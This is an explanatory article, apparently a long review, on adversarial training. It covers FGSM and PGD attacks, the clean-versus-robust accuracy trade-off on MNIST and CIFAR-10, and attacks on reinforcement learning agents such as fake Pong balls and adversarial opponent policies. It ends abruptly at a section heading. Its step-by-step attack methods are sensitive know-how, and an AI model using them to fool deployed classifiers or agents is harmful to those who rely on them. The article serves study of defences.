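# Adversarial training: what robustness costs in ordinary performance, for classifiers and for deep reinforcement learning agents

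## How adversarial training works and how its cost is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to attack. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, and ordinary training sets those weights so that the function gives good outputs on a collection of examples. The trained network can still fail badly when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the altered input an adversarial example when it resembles the original but changes the model's prediction in the way the attacker wants. In adversarial training, engineers generate adversarial examples throughout training and train the network on them.

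Adversarial training works within limits, but it often makes the network perform worse on ordinary, unaltered inputs. A NIST slide presentation by Vassilev lists accuracy and adversarial robustness as a pair that no AI system can maximise together. A common claim is that the loss in performance is largest for agents that learn by reinforcement learning (by trial, error and reward), though some measurements on such agents show a gain.

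### An adversarial example in numbers

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and outputs "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. With weights $w = (1, -2, 1)$ and input $x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.3)$, the score is $0.6 - 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5$, so the output is "yes". An attacker who can change each input number by at most 0.2 lowers the first and third numbers, whose weights are positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The input becomes $(0.4, 0.4, 0.1)$ and the score becomes $0.4 - 0.8 + 0.1 = -0.3$, so the output changes to "no".

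The score fell by $0.2 \times (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.8$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that, in general, the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one number, $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is how many numbers the input has. Because $n$ is large for images, a small change to each pixel can shift the score a lot. With 784 pixels and an average weight of 0.1, changing each pixel by only 0.01 also moves the score by about 0.8.

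Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small digit images. The classifier got 1.6% of the digits wrong before the attack and 99% wrong after it. The attack used $\epsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where 0 means no ink and 1 means full ink, and people can still read digits altered by that much. Random noise of the same size changes the classifier's score far less, because its upward and downward pushes mostly cancel.

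The limit $\epsilon$ is the attack budget, and it needs a norm, meaning a rule for measuring the size of a change. The commonest choice is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the size of the largest single entry: $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. All the inputs that an attacker can reach from $x$ then form the $\epsilon$-ball around it,

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

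which, despite the name, is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three. (Units vary. Some researchers give $\epsilon$ on a 0-to-1 scale and others in steps of the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, so a budget of 8 on the second scale is about 0.03 on the first.) Other norms permit other attacks. The $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a great deal.

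### The two objectives and one training step

Standard training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label $y$. Adversarial training, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate it, puts a maximum inside the average:

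$$\underbrace{\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]}_{\text{standard}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]}_{\text{adversarial}}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over examples. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$, within budget, that makes the loss largest. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small. The label stays the same, so an altered 3 still counts as a 3. With $\epsilon = 0$ the two objectives are identical.

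For the linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst change lowers each example's margin, the score in favour of the correct label, by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Adversarial training is therefore the same as ordinary training with that sum subtracted from every margin. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that this penalty can have little effect on a model whose answers are confident and correct. A model that already fits its data poorly will fit it worse, which is one way adversarial training can reduce ordinary performance.

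Deep networks offer no such formula, so the trainer has to search, and the search uses gradients. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ records, for each input number, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every number by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

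This would be exactly right if the loss were linear across the whole ball. Goodfellow and colleagues took the method's success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this and found that the networks were markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The attack still works, but this finding puts the linearity explanation in doubt for deep networks.

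Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger search. It takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one pulls the result back into the ball, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

One step of adversarial training then goes like this, with the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. The trainer draws a batch of photographs and moves each to a random starting point within its ball, with a budget of 8 out of 255. Holding the weights fixed, the trainer takes seven PGD steps of size 2. Only then do the weights change. The trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the altered photographs, and moves the weights a little against it:

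$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The next batch meets a slightly different network and needs a fresh attack. Seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights make eight per batch, where standard training needs one.

Each training step is computed at one altered input but is meant to reduce the worst loss over the whole ball. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, guarantees that it does when the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds here, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

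The quality of the search for adversarial examples matters a lot. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against FGSM alone, with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to resist only FGSM. PGD still fooled them, and they also did poorly on unaltered images. Training on random noise is not an adequate substitute for training on adversarial examples either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST network on randomly perturbed digits, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, while a similar network trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%.

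### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack within a given budget. Leaving the input unchanged is always within budget, so a model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy.

A classifier is robust at an input only if no change within the allowed ball changes its prediction. Testers can seldom check every change, so they measure accuracy against the attacks they have. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and it drops as attacks improve. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 random starts. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks, since measuring it involves no attack.

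### Agents, rewards and returns

A classifier gives a single answer, but a reinforcement learning agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what happens next. In the Atari game Pong, for example, two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The state $s$ is the full situation of the game, including where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), it was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The action $a$ is a paddle movement, and the reward $r$ is a number the game returns, here a point won or lost. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes that choice.

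The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards over time. During training, later rewards usually count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. The action value

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\big]$$

is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ after that. One family of agents, deep Q-networks, estimates this value for every available action and takes the action with the highest.

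Clean return is the total reward an agent collects without interference, and attacked return is the total it collects while an attacker interferes within a stated budget. Researchers often calculate these test scores without discounting rewards, as Huang and colleagues did. The training objective still has a min-max form, with return in place of loss. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) write it as a search for the policy with the highest return under the worst permitted disturbance.

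Unlike a classifier, a Pong agent has no labels giving the right move in each frame. It also gathers its own examples by playing, so a change in its policy changes the data it learns from. Even to attack such an agent, Huang and colleagues needed a substitute for the missing label. They treated the policy's preferred action as correct and used FGSM to push the network away from it.

### Three ways to attack an agent

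Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for an attack on an agent: its environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy. Most of the evidence on how much robustness reduces ordinary performance comes from attacks on the observations, attacks on the physics of the environment, and attacks by an opponent in the same game.

An observation attack changes what the agent sees but not the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define it as a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with some $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$ of nearby states. The agent chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the environment's next state depends on that action and $s$. They give the example of a car that plans its route from a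 faulty GPS reading and drives into a wall. In Pong, Huang and colleagues made an agent miss the ball with changes so small that converting the image to ordinary 8-bit format would erase them. When they instead limited the size of the changes by the $\ell_1$ norm, the best attack was to paint a fake ball below the real one.

An attack on the physics changes what happens in the world but leaves the agent's observations accurate. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second agent to push simulated robots off balance, for instance by applying a force to the foot of a one-legged hopper. This adversary earned whatever reward the robot lost. The two took turns learning, with one held fixed while the other improved, and the attack budget limited the size of the force. Domain randomisation, by contrast, varies masses or friction at random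 without searching for the worst case. The adversary can learn faster than the robot, which makes the disturbances too harsh and the training unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) traces this problem through several earlier studies.

The attacker can also be another player. In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker had no access to the victim's inputs and no special forces. Its attack was limited only by the rules of a shared simulated game, not by an $\epsilon$. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker never stood up but won 86% of the time by lying on the ground in contorted positions that disrupted the runner's policy. When the researchers fed the runner a fixed, false position for its opponent, so that it could no longer see these contortions, the runner won 99% of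 its games against the same adversary.

Schott and colleagues point out that an attack on the agent's observations affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's action, whereas an attack on the environment's physics affects it either way.

### Which comparison gives the cost

Two comparisons are easy to confuse. One takes a single model and asks how much worse it does under attack. The other takes a robust model and a standard model, with no attack on either, and asks how much worse the robust one does. Only the second measures the cost of adversarial training. The MNIST figures of Mądry and colleagues keep the two apart:

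| Share of digits classified correctly | No attack | FGSM attack, $\epsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.2% | 6.4% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 95.6% |

The top row shows the vulnerability of the standard network, whose accuracy falls by 92.8 points under attack. The right-hand column shows the benefit of adversarial training, which raises accuracy under attack by 89.2 points. The left-hand column shows the cost, a drop of 0.4 points in clean accuracy. MNIST is an easy dataset, and the cost is many times larger on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the clean error of one MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84%.

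For agents too, the effect of adversarial training on ordinary performance has to be measured with no attack under way. Huang and colleagues found that attacks with a budget of 0.001 per pixel often cut an Atari agent's return by half or more, which shows how fragile an ordinary agent is but doesn't measure this effect. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) reports that, with no attack, agents reached slightly fewer of their goals after adversarial retraining (adversarial training of an agent that has already learned in the ordinary way). Pinto and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, but their robust agents earned a higher average return than standard ones on four simulated robots with no disturbance.

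In games, the counterpart of clean return is the result against normal opponents. For example, the runner that Gleave and colleagues gave a false reading was nearly immune to the adversary, but its win rate against the ordinary blocker fell from 53% to 22%. Its robustness came from hiding information rather than from adversarial training, but the loss in ordinary performance is measured the same way.

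Returns are also harder to compare than accuracies because they have no common scale. Pong scores, for example, run from −21 to +21, so a fall from 20 to 10 halves the score but covers only about a quarter of the range. A percentage loss also means little when scores can be negative. Any claim that agents lose more than classifiers therefore depends partly on how one converts between returns and accuracies.

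### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Some of the best-known evidence about robots comes from controllers trained by imitation rather than from reward. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the typical approach, which is to record what an expert observes and does, then train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the observation. When the controller is used, its actions affect what it observes next, as an agent's do, so its mistakes can accumulate as it reaches situations that the expert never met. But its training is ordinary supervised learning on labeled examples.

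*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) reports the cost of adversarial training as a loss of accuracy. It studies a robot that follows a person around. One network, trained on 1,825 labelled pictures, sorts camera images into three gesture classes. Another, trained on 2,705 labelled samples, turns laser scans into one of seven driving commands. The set-up uses no reward. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tests driving, navigation and gesture recognition, and also reports the cost as a loss of accuracy.

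Both are good evidence about what happens when a robust classifier steers a machine, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. An agent that plays badly during adversarial training can also collect poor experience to learn from, which cannot happen with a fixed set of labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues report that simply adding attacked observations to an agent's training experience often made training unstable and the agent worse, and in other cases did little for its robustness against strong attacks.

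## Image classifiers on CIFAR-10: the size of the loss and what has reduced it

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each belonging to one of ten classes, such as frog, ship or truck. Researchers train networks on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000, so one percentage point of test accuracy is 100 photographs. They have reported results at the usual attack budget of 8/255 since 2017, so we can track how far the loss in ordinary accuracy from adversarial training has fallen and why.

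### The first strong result

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network both ways. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points, or about 790 more mistakes on the test set. The adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% of the photographs correctly under 20 steps of PGD. Standard networks have essentially no resistance at this budget. One with 94.78% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 0% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every network it lists.

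When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although they had become accurate classifiers under standard training. A robust network has to keep the whole $\epsilon$-ball around each training image, not just the image itself, on the correct side of its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes from one class to another. That takes a more intricate boundary than standard training does, and a small network can't represent it.

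### TRADES: choosing how much accuracy to give up

Two years later, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a training method called TRADES. It starts from a way of splitting up the errors that a network makes under attack. An attacker succeeds on an image either because the network gets it wrong anyway, or because the network gets it right but the image lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. So

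$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}},$$

where $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the error rate under attack, $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary error rate and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of images that are correctly classified but too close to the boundary. For the 2017 network, the error under attack was 54.2%, made up of 12.7% ordinary error and 41.5% boundary error.

The two parts can pull against each other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no ordinary errors. But every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so an attacker can change every answer, and the error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its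 error under attack is only 50%. (Whether real photographs force a similar choice is a separate question.)

TRADES gives each part of the error its own term in the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{L\big(f(x), y\big)}_{\text{accuracy}} + \beta \underbrace{\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)}_{\text{stability}}\Big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output, a probability for each class. The first term is the standard loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises any difference between the outputs on the unaltered and altered images, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images. The weight $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$) sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Mądry and colleagues' objective has no such weight and trains the network on altered images only.

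Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 at ten values of $\beta$. Three of them show the pattern:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20 steps of PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by more than 5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy varied by only about a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights, probably because the digits are much easier to classify.

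With a larger network and a weight of $\beta = 1$, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the 2017 method under the same attack. Increasing $\beta$ to 6 raised robust accuracy to a record 56.61% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.92%, below that of the 2017 network. A standard network of the same design reached 95.29% clean accuracy, so TRADES lost 6.7 points at the lower weight and 10.4 at the higher one.

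### More images, first collected and then generated

The next improvement came from more training data. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) started from a simplified problem with two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, one for each label. Earlier work had shown that if $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for reasonable clean accuracy, reasonable robust accuracy takes roughly $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many, a factor that becomes large when there are many dimensions. Carmon and colleagues proved that the extra examples do not need labels. This fits the TRADES objective, whose stability term doesn't contain the label $y$.

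They tested the idea on photographs with a method called robust self-training. They used a standard network, accurate but not robust, to predict labels for 500,000 unlabelled images from the much larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected. Then they trained a new network with TRADES on the original and added images. It reached 89.7% clean and 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images.

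Extra images also help standard training, so a fair comparison is with a standard network trained on the same images. Carmon and colleagues trained one that scored 96.4% on clean images and 0% under attack. Their robust network still scored 6.7 points lower on clean images. In a second experiment, on photographs of house numbers, they removed the labels from 531,000 labelled images. Adding these images to the training data raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the labels added at most one more point.

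When half a million suitable photographs are not available, extra training images can be generated. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) did this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images step by step. The model was trained only on CIFAR-10. The best network from earlier work with an older diffusion model reached 88.74% clean and 66.11% robust accuracy. With a newer diffusion model and 50 million generated images, Wang and colleagues reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy.

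Smaller experiments by Wang and colleagues show why generated images help. Without them, a network's robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 54.4% after 91 of 400 passes through the data, then fell to 45.3% by the end. Its accuracy on attacked training images kept rising, and the gap between training and test robust accuracy grew to nearly 60 points. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The network memorises how to resist attacks on particular images and doesn't learn to resist them in general. With a million generated images, the decline disappeared, robust accuracy rose to 63.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 91.1%. Increasing the number of generated images to 50 million added only about one more point of robust accuracy at this network size, so they used a larger network for their best result.

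Image quality also mattered. When the diffusion model took 5 steps per image instead of 20, its images resembled real photographs much less, and the classifier trained on them had 57.8% robust accuracy and 88.9% clean accuracy.

More data also reduced the clean accuracy lost by raising the TRADES weight $\beta$ to gain robustness. With a million generated images, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. In the 2019 experiments, which used a smaller network, the same change lowered it by 3.5 points. With the generated images, raising $\beta$ further, from 5 to 8, lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

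Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating extra images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training also improves when the classifier learns to match the diffusion model's internal representations of an image.

### Scaling up, and what it costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more data could go. They trained networks of many sizes on generated datasets of different size and quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss under attack. In its simplest form it is

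$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the fit supplies. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last one, $E$, is the loss that remains however large they get. Better generated images lower both $B$ and $E$.

According to the fit, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with less than a third as many weights on more images, and got 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. Their largest run reached 93.68% and 73.71%. It beat the 2023 network by 3 points in robust accuracy but only 0.4 points in clean accuracy, so this round of scaling did little to close the gap in clean accuracy.

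The largest run used 300 million generated images, 6,000 times as many as the original training set. With ten-step attacks, each training step took about nine times as much computation as a standard one. The whole run took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. That is a few percent of the computation used to train the first 7-billion-parameter Llama, a general-purpose language model, which took about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations by Bartoldson and colleagues' method of estimation.

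With further scaling, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Getting close to that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. Even so, there is little reason to expect that larger versions of the same method will solve the problem.

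### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

A cheaper remedy leaves training alone and combines two finished networks, one standard and one robust. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average their output probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x).$$

An attacker can make the standard network give a wrong answer with almost complete confidence. The method still works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, with or without an attack. The standard network can therefore correct the robust one when the robust one is unsure, but has too little weight to overrule it otherwise.

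Suppose $\alpha = 0.8$ and the standard network always puts its full probability on one class. On an unaltered photograph of a dog, the standard network predicts "dog", while the robust network gives 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". The mixture gives "cat" $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ and "dog" $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, so it correctly predicts "dog". On an attacked photograph of a cat, the standard network wrongly predicts "dog", but the robust network gives 0.6 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog". The mixture gives "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.36, so it predicts "cat".

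In general, the robust network determines the combined prediction when its lead over the other class is larger than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 0.25 here. If $\alpha$ were below one half, the required lead would be more than 1, which is impossible, so the attacker would only have to fool the standard network. Bai and colleagues also transform the robust network's outputs before mixing, using a formula with three adjustable numbers. This widens the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers.

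On CIFAR-10, the mixture reached 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy under attacks that Bai and colleagues had adapted to target it. The robust network alone had about 93.3% and 71.1%, so the mixture gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.4 points of robust accuracy. The trade-off was much better on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where the mixture gained 7.86 points and lost 0.87. The method adds no training, but it needs a robust network that has already been trained, and running two networks takes at least 25% more computation per image than running the robust one alone.

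### The gap in 2026

The table shows clean and robust accuracy from 2017 onwards. All the robust accuracies are measured against AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. Bai and colleagues used a strengthened version of AutoAttack for their mixed classifier.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
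| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES with 500,000 unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| TRADES with 50 million generated images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Mixed classifier, 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| TRADES with 300 million generated images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last of these still led RobustBench in April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on the leaderboard with standard ones, and noted that the newest entry dates from 2024. The best standard classifier in the comparison has 99.50% clean accuracy. The leading robust one is 5.8 points below that, and the ten most robust average 5.85 points below it.

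The accuracy gap between the leading robust classifier and the best standard one is now about 5.8 percentage points, down from 7.9 in 2017. But the ratio of their error rates has grown, because standard classifiers have improved too. The 2017 robust network made about 2.6 times as many errors on ordinary photographs as its standard counterpart, while today's leading robust classifier makes more than 12 times as many as the best standard one (6.3% against 0.5%).

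Adversarial training accounts for only part of the 5.8 points, because the best standard classifiers also have different designs and some of them learned from very large outside image collections. To isolate the effect of training, Bunzel also matched each robust network with a standard one of the same or a similar design, which reduced the average gap across the leaderboard from 12.0 points to 7.6. For the 2023 network with 93.25% accuracy, the match is a standard network with 95.34%, a gap of 2.1 points. That figure is probably too low, because the standard network is smaller and was trained without generated images. With the best current methods, making a classifier robust most likely lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 2 and 6 points.

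The loss is also smaller on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust classifiers are 21.2 points below the best standard one in ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, they are 13.1 points below it, even though the attack budget there is half as large.

Researchers are still working on the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares a new training method with nine earlier ones on CIFAR-100 and reports that the new method has the highest average of clean and robust accuracy. Bunzel declines to combine the two measures because an average weights them equally. A user who seldom expects an attack would give clean accuracy much more weight.

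### Why the scores depend on the attack and the budget

As on MNIST, stronger attacks lower the measured robust accuracy. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD, 45.8% against 20 steps, and about 44% against AutoAttack in RobustBench's tests. For the networks of Zhang and colleagues and of Carmon and colleagues, robust accuracy was about 3 points lower against AutoAttack than against the attacks in the original papers.

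A defence that barely reduces clean accuracy may not work. The late-2020 leaderboard includes several published methods with clean accuracy around 90% and robust accuracy below 2%. One of them had 93.79% clean accuracy, which would have been excellent for a robust network at the time, but its robust accuracy was 0.26%.

AutoAttack can be too weak as well. MeanSparse, the second-ranked method on the current leaderboard, modifies the leading network after training. The modified network scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would put it first, but only 73.10% against a stronger attack. *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit such attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate a network's robustness.

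The score also depends on what the attacker knows, and all the figures above assume full access to the network. Mądry and colleagues' robust network classified 64.2% of the images correctly when they built their attacks on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they built them on a standard network, almost as many as with no attack.

Each score applies to only one budget and one norm. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did as well or better when the budget was smaller than in training, but the accuracy of their MNIST network dropped sharply once the budget rose slightly above the one used in training. Many researchers also test CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, which measures the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares). This attack is weaker, and robust networks average 3.5 points less clean accuracy than standard networks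 of the same design, instead of 7.6. A separate network that Wang and colleagues trained for this test reached 95.54% clean and 84.86% robust accuracy.

### Attacked images that people cannot classify either

Adversarial training and testing both rely on the assumption that an attack does not change an image's correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues questioned this for CIFAR-10. They showed the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network misclassified to three people and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid, and some of these no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had in effect changed the image into one of a different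 animal or vehicle.

On average, the three people classified about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. Assuming they would also have classified the 7,371 images that the network got right correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the 90% at which the fitted scaling curve levels off. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robust accuracy on this benchmark is impossible, since some of the attacked images no longer match their labels.

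The evidence for a limit below 100% is good, but the evidence for 90% in particular is weak. The only three human raters were all members of the research team. They also made mistakes on the unattacked versions of the same photographs, so the attack didn't cause every error. The images were made to fool one network, and other studies have found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on standard ones, so the share of invalid images could differ between networks.

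Ambiguous images also explain only part of the shortfall. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The network still misclassifies about 1,900 attacked images that people can usually recognise.

The same problem may lower clean accuracy. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used during training can produce invalid images too. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer and the network is still trained to call it a horse, the network is learning from a wrong label. This could be one reason why adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

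## A two-feature problem: is the conflict between accuracy and robustness unavoidable?

Researchers disagree about whether the remaining loss of clean accuracy can be eliminated, and they have a similar dispute about agents. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a small problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. This proves that the conflict can be unavoidable, but not that it is for photographs. Other researchers attribute the loss to too little training data, poor training methods, networks that are too small, or a definition of robustness that requires wrong answers.

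### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

The task is to guess a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input consists of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$ is the normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $p = 0.95$, $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature matches it only about 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 weak features has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.033$. That mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

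Suppose an attacker can change each number by at most $\epsilon = 0.2$. The strong feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.2 can't alter its sign. But the attacker can subtract $0.2y$ from all the weak features, which moves their mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$ and makes them look exactly like weak features of the opposite label.

| Classifier | No attack | Attack with $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
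| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues call $x_1$ a robust feature and the others non-robust features. Standard training relies on the non-robust features because they improve accuracy, but adversarial training discards them. For a linear classifier, a unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.1 to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.2, so the best weight is zero. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for one common type of linear classifier, with slightly more informative weak features ($\eta$ of at least $4/\sqrt{d}$). Standard training gives that classifier more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it clean and robust accuracy of $p$. The classifier loses almost 5 points of clean accuracy even though adversarial training works perfectly here.

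### Why no classifier can have both

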